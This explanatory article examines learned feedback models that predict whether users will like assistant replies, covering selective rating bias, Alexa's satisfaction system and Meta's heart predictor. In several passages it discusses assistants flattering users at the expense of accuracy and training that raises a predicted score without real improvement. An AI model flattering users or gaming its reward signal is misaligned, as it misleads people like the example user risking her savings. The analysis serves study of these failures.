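# Predicting Which Assistant Replies Users Will Like: Learned Feedback Models in Place of Explicit Ratings

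## What a feedback model predicts

Most chat assistants let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up, a heart or a score from 1 to 5, but few users do. Developers therefore train feedback models, which take a conversation and a reply as input and predict how likely the user is to approve of the reply, or how strongly. Developers can compute this output, called the predicted like, for any reply, rated or not. They use it to monitor an assistant's quality, compare versions of a model, choose among candidate replies and train the assistant itself. The idea is older than today's assistants. Recommendation systems have long learned from clicks and views, and by 2020 Amazon was predicting how satisfied Alexa users were.

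A feedback model gives a number to each reply an assistant might send. Suppose a user, Dana, tells an assistant that she plans to quit her job and put her $30,000 in savings into a coffee van. Three hundred people walk past the site each day, and she assumes that two hundred of them will buy a cup. She asks whether the plan is sound. One possible reply calls it exciting and well thought out, and offers to help name the van. Another says that two in three is far too high an estimate, that she would sell fifteen cups a day if one in twenty people bought one, and that she could rent a van for a weekend before quitting.

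### Four things a high number could mean

A feedback model's prediction that a user will like a reply could mean that the user will press "like", or that they will be satisfied whether or not they press anything. It could also mean that a trained annotator who reads the exchange and applies written guidelines would judge the reply good, or that the reply serves the user's interests, so that they are better off a year later. People who discuss feedback models often don't distinguish between these meanings, which does no harm as long as all four give the same answer.

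The log directly records only the button press. Satisfaction is a judgement the user makes, which no algorithm can observe directly. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on personalising assistants, describes the user's behaviour as indirect evidence of it. The user's interests are even harder to observe, because advice can go on shaping a person's beliefs and decisions after the conversation ends. *Position* (2026) gives this lasting influence as one reason not to optimise assistants mainly to please the user in the next turn.

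Satisfied users often leave without rating the reply. Dana might find the critical reply just what she needed and close the app without pressing anything. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) had Alexa ask a small sample of users whether it had answered their question. Only 4,729 of 7,447 cases had a usable yes or no. In the largest group of remaining cases, the users said nothing, and annotators judged that most of them had got what they asked for.

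Annotators can also misread the people who do respond. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed conversations from a Chinese assistant to three experts, each with more than three years' work in customer service call centres. Each expert judged 50 cases, half with positive user feedback and half with negative. They matched the users' feedback in 66%, 68% and 74% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators of Alexa did far better, agreeing with users' yes-or-no answers 97.4% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because most of the answers were "yes". The answers skewed that way partly because Alexa could not ask users who had cut it off. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was still good at 0.79. The kind of request probably explains much of the difference between the two results. An outsider can usually tell whether Alexa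 answered a question about rain, but has much less to go on in guessing how a user will take bad news.

It is hard to judge from a transcript how satisfied a user was, even for annotators asked to do so. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate conversations about films from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The reliability of one worker's satisfaction rating was 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and averaging the ratings of about five workers raised it to 0.69. Annotators who agree with each other may still disagree with the user. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), an AI model acting as the annotator favoured one chatbot, but the caregivers who talked to it rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical.

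Users can be satisfied with a reply that isn't useful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of standing instructions. When told to put accuracy first, the model answered 81.9% of factual questions correctly after a simulated user pushed back, compared with 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree and validate above all. Human participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet when people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had drafted, the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, similarly found that 599 participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones.

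Explicit choices can miss usefulness in the same way. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three assistants and picked one to continue with. One was neutral, one was challenging, and one was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of people. They were more likely than the others to explain their choice by saying the assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. If Dana hearts the flattering reply and then loses her savings, her heart was sincere but didn't measure whether the reply served her interests.

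An annotator who does not know who is asking can misjudge how well a reply serves that person. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had an AI judge score the safety of health and financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, the same advice fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 once the judge had a profile of the user. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the judge was an AI, but scores fell for all three assistants they examined. Even a full profile leaves out some differences between users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a business adviser built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, or a standard business guide. Owners whose firms had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of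 Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the gap between weak and strong firms appears to come from which advice the owners chose to implement, not from the advice they received, so an annotator could not have detected it by reading the replies.

### The quantity and its name

The context is the conversation before the reply being judged, including the user's latest message. Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is evidence of approval or disapproval in what the user says or does next, such as rephrasing the question. A heart reaction is explicit feedback by this definition, though Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who built Meta's predictor of heart reactions, call it implicit in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

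With *c* for the context and *r* for the reply, a feedback model trained on likes estimates P(like | *c*, *r*), the probability of a like given both. That probability is a product of two others:

P(like | *c*, *r*) = P(rates | *c*, *r*) × P(like | rates, *c*, *r*)

The first factor is the chance that the user rates the reply, and the second is the chance that a rating is a like. A model trained to separate likes from everything else predicts the product of the two, while one trained to separate likes from dislikes predicts something closer to the second factor. These models can rank replies differently. Suppose 3% of users similar to Dana rate the critical reply and half of those ratings are likes, while 1% rate the flattering reply and 90% of those ratings are likes. The critical reply then scores higher on the product (1.5% to 0.9%) but lower on the second factor (50% to 90%).

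A reward model is any model whose score developers use as the target when training an assistant. The term refers to how a model is used, so developers can monitor quality with a feedback model and later use the same model as a reward model without changing its weights.

### Before and after the user responds

A feedback model's uses depend on when it runs. Before Dana responds, the model can predict her reaction only from the context and the assistant's reply. A model that needs only those inputs can score unsent replies, so a developer can use it to help choose between the flattering and critical candidates, or to train the assistant on replies that no user will read.

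The task gets much easier once Dana has sent her next message. "Great, I'm handing in my notice on Monday" and "You haven't even looked at my numbers" both leave little doubt about how she took the reply. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that estimated its users' satisfaction during the conversation. They found that the bot's own utterance was a poor guide to satisfaction and that the user's response was a much better one. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the bot asked what it should have said instead.

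An estimate made after the user reacts comes too late to choose the reply, but it works well for measurement and produces labels. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model uses the user's reaction to score the assistant's attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0, or gives no score if the reaction is unclear. A developer can use labels like these from ordinary conversations to train a second model that predicts the score before the user responds.

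Dana answers only the reply she received, so no amount of logging can record how she would have answered the other one. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that learns to predict the user's answer to each of its drafts before sending one. For the draft it sends, the training target is the user's actual answer. For the discarded drafts, a simulated user supplies the answers, so those targets are only as accurate as the simulation.

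The words "online" and "offline" do not reliably mark this distinction. In *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019) call a prediction online if it runs after each turn without information from later turns, and contrast it with prediction over the whole conversation. Han and colleagues call an evaluation offline if it needs no live users.

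### Scores, rankings and experiments

The usual measure of a feedback model is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liked reply scores above a randomly chosen reply that was not liked. Suppose two liked replies score 0.8 and 0.5, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The liked reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Han and colleagues chose this measure partly because it does not depend on the share of liked replies in the data, which often shifts.

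AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, even though the reply with an 80% predicted probability of a like now has 8%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, users like about 80 of every 100 replies that it gives a probability of 0.8. A developer needs calibration to estimate last week's like rate, but needs only the right order to pick the better of two replies.

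But a high AUROC does not guarantee that order, because the pairs it compares usually come from different conversations. If users who ask for poems like more replies than users who ask about tax forms, a model that could only tell poems from tax forms would have an AUROC well above 0.5, but it would give the same prediction for both of Dana's replies. This matters for best-of-N, where the system generates N candidate replies to one context and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 2 and predicted likes of 0.7 for the flattering reply and 0.4 for the critical one, Dana receives the flattering reply.

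Developers find out how real users respond to such a change by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the product. If one version gets 500 likes on 500,000 replies and another gets 600 on the same number, random assignment makes it unlikely that the second did better just because its users were friendlier. The test measures only the outcome the developer counts, so counting likes does not show whether Dana kept her savings.

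### The argument for substitution

Developers who rely on predicted likes are relying on an argument, whether or not they spell it out. Its conclusion is that predicted likes can do the work of explicit ratings, both in measuring an assistant and in improving it. It has four premises:

1. Explicit ratings are too few and too selective to use alone.
2. A model can predict the ratings for unrated replies.
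3. A rating reflects what the user wants.
4. That link still holds when developers choose replies for their high predicted rating.

If a large and representative share of users rated replies, a developer could monitor quality by averaging the ratings, without a model. Ratings are far too sparse for that. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, rated about 0.6% of turns. Even plentiful ratings would not be enough for choosing among candidate replies, because users can't rate a reply before they see it.

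A feedback model is a good substitute for scarce ratings only if it correctly predicts the ratings users never gave. The more that users who rate differ from users who don't, the less a developer should trust either the raw ratings or a model trained on them. Testing the model on further ratings will not expose its errors about users who give none. At Alexa, Park and colleagues hedged against this by using the user's own answer where there was one. Otherwise, they used the prediction of a model trained on such answers if its confidence was high, and a model trained on annotators' judgements if it was not.

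Even a model that forecasts every press correctly is only as good a guide to what the user wants as the presses themselves, and "what the user wants" can mean what satisfies Dana or what serves her. What people say they want is also an uncertain guide to what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared survey answers with ratings from 1,396 people. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. The third premise is unnecessary for forecasting ratings, but anyone who wants a better assistant needs it.

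The fourth premise is needed because selection favours replies that the model overrates. If four candidate replies each have a true 50% chance of a like, and the feedback model is equally likely to score each one 10 points too high or 10 points too low, best-of-N will pick an overrated reply 15 times in 16, because it fails to do so only when all four errors are downward. The model's errors cancel on average across all candidates, but nearly every reply that reaches a user has an inflated score. Training repeats this selection many thousands of times and can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

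An A/B test can catch one form of this problem, in which predicted likes rise but real likes do not. It can't detect cases where real likes also rise but users are worse off, which flattery can cause. This danger arises in practice. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts.

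## Why explicit ratings are scarce and unrepresentative

The first premise is that explicit ratings are too few and too selective to use alone. Scarcity is easier to show than selectivity, because collecting ratings always takes someone's money, time or patience.

### What a rating costs

Paid annotators give a developer the most control, but they are slow and expensive. When Park and colleagues built their satisfaction system for Alexa, outside developers had written tens of thousands of "skills" (voice apps) for it, and annotating enough exchanges for every skill would have been too expensive. In the Cider Chat study at Google, annotators gave up on a prompt if they could not choose a label within about three minutes. At three minutes each, the study's 29,900 follow-up prompts would have taken almost 1,500 hours to label.

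Crowdworkers disagree so often that developers pay several of them to judge the same message. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which draws on conversations with the chatbot BlenderBot 3, used a majority vote of three crowdworkers per message. Judging the bot's 2.6 million unrated messages this way would have required nearly eight million judgements.

Users know better than any annotator whether they got what they wanted, but asking them interrupts what they are doing. Alexa therefore asked "Did I answer your question?" after only 0.01% of eligible exchanges. This still produced 1.3 million data points because Alexa had so much traffic. At the same rate, an assistant that sends a million replies a day would ask the question 100 times a day.

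A feedback button under each reply doesn't interrupt users, but few press it. Hong and colleagues point out that pressing it does almost nothing to help users finish their task. In 40,000 sessions with Tencent's assistant, they counted 65 explicit dislikes, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. The users had agreed to share their logs, so even people willing to help improve the product rarely used the button. At Meta, users give a heart to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, according to Han and colleagues. Rates were much higher for BlenderBot 3 in 2022, with a thumbs-up on 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down on 2.2%, but it was a research demonstration and the figures cover only users who agreed to release their conversations. Even so, 69% of users never pressed either button.

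### Thumbs compared with typed reactions

*Reading Between the Lines* tested a signal that requires no extra effort from users, the tone of their next prompt. The researchers sampled 372 Google developers who had each sent Cider Chat more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated each prompt on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the rating as feedback on the previous reply. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as negative. For prompts rated negative, the researchers had a model separate the developer's own words from the pasted text and scored only those words.

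The method could score about 83% of prompts and 67% of conversations, because the first prompt in a conversation has no earlier reply to react to. About 75% of all prompts were neutral, 7% were negative and 1% were positive, so about 8% contained a usable verdict on the previous reply. That is still 13 times the share of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers left those ratings on only about 200 turns, in 2% of conversations.

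Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a prompt that was not neutral. The two signals were associated more strongly than chance would explain, but 32 cases are too few to show how closely they agree. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 50 prompts per category by hand. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.72), and the automatic label matched their final one in 75% of cases. The match was 85% for negative prompts, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. If the neutral figure means that a quarter of the prompts the model labelled neutral actually expressed a verdict, the method missed more verdicts than it found.

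Typed reactions are also selective, because developers whose code still fails have more reason to write back than those whose problem is solved. Only one in eight non-neutral prompts was positive, which would be an implausibly low approval rate for Cider Chat, given that people kept using it. The third of conversations with a single prompt get no score, so the scores don't distinguish developers who got the right answer at once from those who gave up. Tone also depends on the developer's mood and on whether they understood the reply. The study covers a single company. Developers with a more positive average tone were slightly more likely to use the tool in the following four weeks (correlation 0.15).

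### Who presses the button

Some users don't rate replies because they don't know they can. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They recruited partly through AI forums and looked for people who had given feedback, so their finding that 76% had used the thumbs buttons can't be generalized to all users. Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the buttons. Among 78 people who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing about the option (35%).

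*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from interviews with 16 people about feedback, including written corrections as well as ratings. All five inexperienced users said either that they hadn't known they could give feedback or that ChatGPT had never asked for it. The experienced users knew they could, but when a conversation went wrong they typically repeated the request, started again, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One stopped giving feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice. If many users do the same, some of the worst conversations get no rating.

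Claude users who rate replies mostly give a thumbs up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how the assistant can undermine its users' judgement, sampled 563,612 thumbs given between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of them were up. Feedback on other products can be more divided. In the State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana Feedback Analysis*, fewer than 100 people had volunteered an opinion of the state's chatbot. Of those opinions, 41% were positive, 46% negative and only 13% in between.

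### How selective pressing distorts the average

Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 replies, of which 800 please the user and 200 do not. If 1% of pleased users and 5% of displeased users rate the reply, the developer sees 8 likes and 10 dislikes. Approval appears to be 44% when it is actually 80%. More traffic would not fix this, because ten million replies would produce 80,000 likes and 100,000 dislikes, which is the same 44% with a misleadingly small margin of error.

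The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of pleased users for each displeased one:

observed odds = true odds × (press rate of pleased users ÷ press rate of displeased users)

Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and the press rates are in the ratio 1 to 5, so the observed odds are 4 to 5. The developer sees only the observed odds, which many combinations of true odds and press rates would produce. For example, the log would also contain 8 likes and 10 dislikes if 444 of the 1,000 replies had pleased the user and pleased and displeased users had both pressed at a rate of 1.8%.

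By the same rule, Claude's 79.8% thumbs-up share could reflect very different levels of true approval. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate, true approval is about 80%. If displeased users are five times as likely to rate, it is 95%, and if pleased users are twice as likely, it is 66%. Claude's thumbs-up share also rose over the period, from 75.7% to 83.6%. Better replies could explain the rise, but so could a change in who rates or what they rate. Software development, for example, made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations.

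A model trained on the presses inherits the distortion. Take a model that learns to separate likes from dislikes, and a reply with probability *p* of pleasing the user. With the press rates above, the model learns to predict

*p* ÷ (*p* + 5(1 − *p*))

which gives 64% for a reply that pleases 90% of users, 44% for one that pleases 80% and 17% for one that pleases half. The predictions are badly calibrated to users as a whole, yet the replies are still in the right order. A developer choosing between two candidates would lose nothing.

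The five-to-one ratio is harmless only if it is the same for every reply, and at Meta it was not. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the company's character chatbots, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the assistant asked an early clarifying question and gave it only to the final answer. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of likes to dislikes differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well from the kind of conversation alone.

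Differences in how often satisfied users press like can reverse the ranking of two candidate replies. Suppose a clarifying question pleases 90% of users, of whom 0.2% press like, and a long answer based on a guess pleases 70%, of whom 1% press like. A model trained to separate likes from everything else will predict a like rate of 0.18% for the question and 0.7% for the long answer, so it will rank the long answer higher. At Meta, models trained on thumbs ratings favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions.

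Training a model to distinguish liked replies from all others also wrongly treats a missing like as disapproval. In the example of 1,000 replies, 992 have no like, but 792 of those pleased the user. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about copying, since people often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

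### Correcting the bias by calculation or by asking

One remedy is to estimate how selectively people rate replies and adjust for it. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried this in a simulation where they knew the true approval rate. They started with 20,000 replies that GPT-4 had scored, counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, and grouped the replies by topic, dropping about half because they fitted no group. They then simulated users who gave ratings more often when displeased, up to ten times as often in some topics. True approval was 62.5%, but the estimate from the simulated users' ratings was 26%.

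Reweighting the presses to match each topic's share of real traffic raised the estimate only to between 36% and 38%, because displeased users were still over-represented within each topic. The researchers then also assumed that displeased users are typically about two and a half times as likely to press. This raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, and closed most of the remaining gap.

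If that assumption is wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. When the simulated users pressed equally often whether pleased or not, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points and the corrected one by 12.5. An ordinary feedback dashboard shows only how many likes and dislikes arrived, so operators can't read the ratio they need from it, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest they can. In the example of 1,000 replies, it would show 10 dislikes and 8 likes, a ratio of 1.25, when displeased users were five times as likely to press as pleased ones.

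Asking users at random avoids the assumption. If the developer asks after a random 100 of the 1,000 replies and everyone answers truthfully, about 80 will say they were pleased. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, far smaller than the 36-point bias in the button presses, and it shrinks as more users answer. The developer can then calculate from the 80% that 1% of pleased users and 5% of displeased users press the button. Random questions also reach people who never noticed the button.

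But random selection only determines who is asked, and people can still ignore the question. If all 20 displeased users answer and only half of the 80 pleased ones do, approval appears to be 67% instead of 80%. The answers Alexa collected left out users who didn't respond, most of whom seemed satisfied, and users who had interrupted it, who probably were not. Random selection also doesn't change what an answer measures, so a user delighted by bad advice will still say yes.

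### Alexa's three-step system

Park and colleagues on the Alexa team built a system that used the user's own feedback when it was available. Otherwise, it used a prediction from a model trained on such feedback if that prediction was confident, and a model trained on annotators' judgements if it was not.

The team collected answers for only 43 kinds of request, so the model trained on those answers could not cover everything. The annotation model was trained on half a million annotated exchanges of every kind, including those where the user had cut Alexa off. Both models had the same design. Their input was the text of the exchange and of the turns around it, along with data such as the time and the skill that handled the request. Because this input included what the user did next, the models were suited only to monitoring. The team removed the feedback question and its answer from the input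 because they would have revealed the result.

The models' main task was to detect dissatisfaction. The team measured recall, the share of unsatisfying exchanges that a system detects, at the real user response rate of 0.01% and at a hypothetical rate of 10%.

| Sources used | Recall with answers for 0.01% | Recall with answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation model only | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Plus users' own answers | 46.6% | 50.8% |
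| Plus the model trained on answers | 59.9% | 62.7% |

For Alexa, a small number of ratings were far more useful as training data than as a direct measurement. At the real rate, users gave so few answers that the answers themselves made almost no difference. The model trained on those answers raised recall by 13 points, a relative gain of 28.7%. It also raised precision, the share of flagged exchanges that really were unsatisfying, from 77.2% to 80.6%. Without that model, asking a thousand times as many users would have raised recall by only four points.

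The test scored the system against users' own answers where the team had them and against annotators' judgements everywhere else, including for users who had stayed silent or interrupted. For users who gave no answer, it could therefore show only whether the system agreed with the annotators, not whether it was right. Part of the gain may come from matching users' answers more closely, since a model trained on those answers has an advantage when it is scored against them.

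## Training on button presses

Developers can most easily test the second premise, that a model can predict ratings for unrated replies, when the label is a real button press, because they can compare the predictions with later presses. With Alexa's system, they could do this only for the few users who answered its question. P[Love], a model that Han and colleagues built at Meta, is easier to check because it predicts only whether a user will give a reply a heart. It did well when they tested it on single replies and on whole versions of Meta's assistant. But much of what it predicts is when people use hearts, which is not the same as when they are pleased.

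### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI could react to a reply with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and connected to long-term satisfaction. They admit that such choices often begin with "vibes", but they also looked at retention, meaning whether a new user was still active between the 8th and 14th day after first using the assistant. They calculated the share of each user's first-day replies that got each reaction, then used logistic regression to relate those shares to retention, controlling for factors such as how many prompts the user sent that day.

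The regression gives an odds ratio for each reaction. The odds of retention are the number of users who stay divided by the number who leave. When the share of replies with a given reaction rises by 10 percentage points, these odds are multiplied by that reaction's ratio. The last column below applies each ratio to a product that would otherwise keep 30% of its new users, a figure chosen only for illustration.

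| Reaction | Odds ratio for a 10-point rise | Retention, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

The team trained on hearts because they had the strongest positive link with retention and, from a reading of the data, seemed to go mostly to encouraging replies. Thumbs-down had a negative link with retention that was about as strong (an odds ratio of 0.93, compared with 1.08 for hearts), so a developer who mainly wanted to find bad replies could have chosen thumbs-down on the same evidence.

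These ratios don't show that people stay because of the replies they give hearts to. Someone who enjoys chatting with an assistant will probably give more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the assistant writes. Holding the number of prompts constant removes only part of that difference between people. Even a causal effect would be tiny. Hearts go to about 0.1% of replies, so a 10-point rise is a hundred times the usual rate. Doubling the rate to 0.2% would lift retention from 30% to about 30.02%.

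### Building the classifier

The training data consisted of a million examples from Meta AI's logs. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if not. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the examples would have had hearts, so the team over-represented replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the data, or 100,000 examples.

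The model is a version of Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Its last layer normally gives a probability for every possible next word. Han and colleagues replaced that layer with a classification head, which turns the model's internal representation of the conversation into a single number, *z*. The predicted probability of a heart is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

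Training adjusts the model to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss over all *N* examples, where *y* is the label:

L = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Only one of the two terms counts for any example. If the model gives a reply a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 if the reply has a heart and 0.11 if it doesn't. For a group of replies that the model can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when *p* equals the share of them with hearts, so if 30 out of 100 have hearts, the best output is 0.3. Developers can therefore read the output as a probability, but only for the training data, where hearts are a hundred times more common than in real conversations.

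### Correcting for the extra hearts

Adding hearts to the training data distorts the probabilities in the same way as selective pressing distorts an average. It multiplies the odds of a heart by a constant, and dividing by that constant undoes it:

real odds = model's odds × (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9)

The correction multiplies the model's odds by about 0.009, so an output of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes a probability of about 0.9%.

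| Model's output | Probability of a heart in real use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction doesn't change the order of replies, so it matters only when developers need the probabilities themselves, for example to forecast how many hearts a version will get or to weigh the chance of a heart against the downside of a longer reply. It also relies on random sampling within each group. If a team had left out short conversations only when they had no heart, no single factor would correct the probabilities.

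Developers should correct each score before averaging. Suppose 98 replies score 0.01 and two score 0.6, for an average of 0.022. Correcting that average gives a predicted rate of hearts of 0.02%, but correcting each score first gives 0.036%, because the two high-scoring replies account for three-quarters of the expected hearts. Uncorrected averages are even further off. One version of Meta's assistant had an average P[Love] score of 0.0221 on a fixed set of prompts, about 22 times the rate at which its users actually gave hearts. Han and colleagues checked calibration by plotting predicted against observed rates, and found the curves reasonable. A curve based on data with extra hearts would still need this correction before it applied to real users.

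### How well it predicts single replies

The team tested P[Love] on single replies from 5,000 conversations that took place after the training data ended. The AUROC was 0.85, so a reply with a heart scored higher than one without it 85% of the time. The test set probably had extra hearts too, because at the natural rate 5,000 conversations would contain only about five, and the standard error of the AUROC would be around 0.1.

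Scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with reply length, so length explains about 1% of the variation in scores. This is a strength, given that models trained on thumbs ratings for Meta's character chatbots came to favour wordy replies.

Hearts are so rare that almost none of the replies P[Love] flags will get one, despite its high AUROC. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that flags half of the replies with hearts and 7% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.85 allows. Out of a million replies, 1,000 get hearts, and the model flags 500 of them along with about 70,000 that get none. Only one flagged reply in 141 has a heart. That is seven times the average rate, so the flag is informative, but it is too weak to support the claim that a particular user liked a particular reply.

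### What a missing heart means

Since a missing heart is not a dislike, P[Love] learned from positive and unlabelled data, in which some positives are labelled and everything else is undetermined. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) distinguishes between labelled positives that are an unbiased sample of all positives and those that are a biased sample. If the sample is unbiased, every pleased user is equally likely to give a heart, so a model trained on hearts still ranks replies by how well they please users.

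P[Love]'s AUROC is too high for hearts to be an unbiased sample of pleasing replies, unless Meta's assistant displeased most of its users. If the sample were unbiased, pleasing replies without hearts would look just like those with hearts, and no model could separate them better than chance. If 80% of the replies without hearts pleased the user, a perfect model would score 0.5 against those and 1 against the other 20%, for an AUROC of 0.6. An AUROC of 0.85 is possible only if at most 30% of the replies without hearts were pleasing. It is much more likely that users give hearts to a particular kind of pleasing reply, and that P[Love] has learned to recognise that kind.

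The data fit this explanation. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The replies that P[Love] scored highest were often emotional or empathetic messages or farewells, such as one that told the user they were loved and should keep shining. Of the two possible replies to Dana, the one offering to help name the coffee van fits this pattern much better than the one questioning her sales estimate.

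P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, even though some hearts in the training data went to factual answers. Users had perceived those answers as correct, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to withhold the heart. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. That limit is sensible, and a developer therefore cannot use a rise in predicted hearts as evidence that an assistant has become more accurate.

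P[Love] also sometimes gives low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns down their request. The team tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the training examples that caused this bias, but this barely reduced it. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety model when they later trained an assistant on P[Love]. A developer who monitors quality with P[Love] alone doesn't have that protection, and may see the average score fall after an update that makes the assistant better at refusing dangerous requests.

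### Why averages are easier to forecast

To decide whether to release a new version, a developer needs to know whether it will get more hearts overall, not which replies will get them. This is easier to predict because averaging reduces the noise in individual scores. If scores for individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 10,000 replies has a standard error of 0.0005. Giving both versions the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because neither version benefits from easier conversations.

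Live tests are imprecise by comparison. A million replies bring in about 1,000 hearts, and two equally good versions tested on a million replies each can easily differ by up to 9% by chance. A model's forecast is therefore attractive even to a company with very heavy traffic, and it is available before any user has seen the new version.

But averaging removes only errors that differ at random from one reply to the next. Suppose P[Love] scores every reply that says goodbye 0.02 too high, and the share of such replies is 10 percentage points higher in a new version than in the old one. The new version's average will then be 0.002 too high relative to the old version's, whether the test uses 10,000 prompts or 10 million.

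Han and colleagues tested these forecasts on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly to earn hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 real prompts, and the team compared its average P[Love] score with the change in how often users gave hearts, which A/B tests had already measured. The correlation was 0.95. Other signals gave similar results, but the team warns that long-term outcomes such as retention, and signals with little connection to a particular reply, are much harder to forecast.

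### What ten versions can show

With ten independent versions, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.95 is about 0.80 to 0.99, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. However, the correlation is weak evidence that P[Love] can rank versions that are close in quality, which is where a developer most needs help. If five older versions had low scores and few hearts, and five newer ones had much higher scores and more hearts, the correlation could reach 0.95 even if P[Love] could not rank the versions within either group. A correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would be just as high if every predicted change were twice the real one.

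Ten versions also don't show why hearts increased. Suppose each new version was both warmer and more accurate than the last, and users gave more hearts because of the accuracy. P[Love], which mostly responds to warmth, would still have forecast every increase, but it would fail on the first version that was warmer without being more accurate. Successive versions of an assistant usually differ in many ways at once, so past A/B tests can't separate the effect of warmth from that of accuracy, but an experiment that changed only the tone could.

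Users also adapt to the assistant they get, which a fixed set of prompts can't capture. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that help people write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the first model's drafts are mostly generic and the second's are mostly excellent. People who get an excellent draft trust the model with a more difficult email next, so the second model gets more difficult emails. Its success rate on the next request overall is only 72.2%, against 83.3% for the first model, even though it is much better at difficult emails (70% against 30%). A test on fixed prompts would favour the second model, while an A/B test that counted usable drafts would favour the first.

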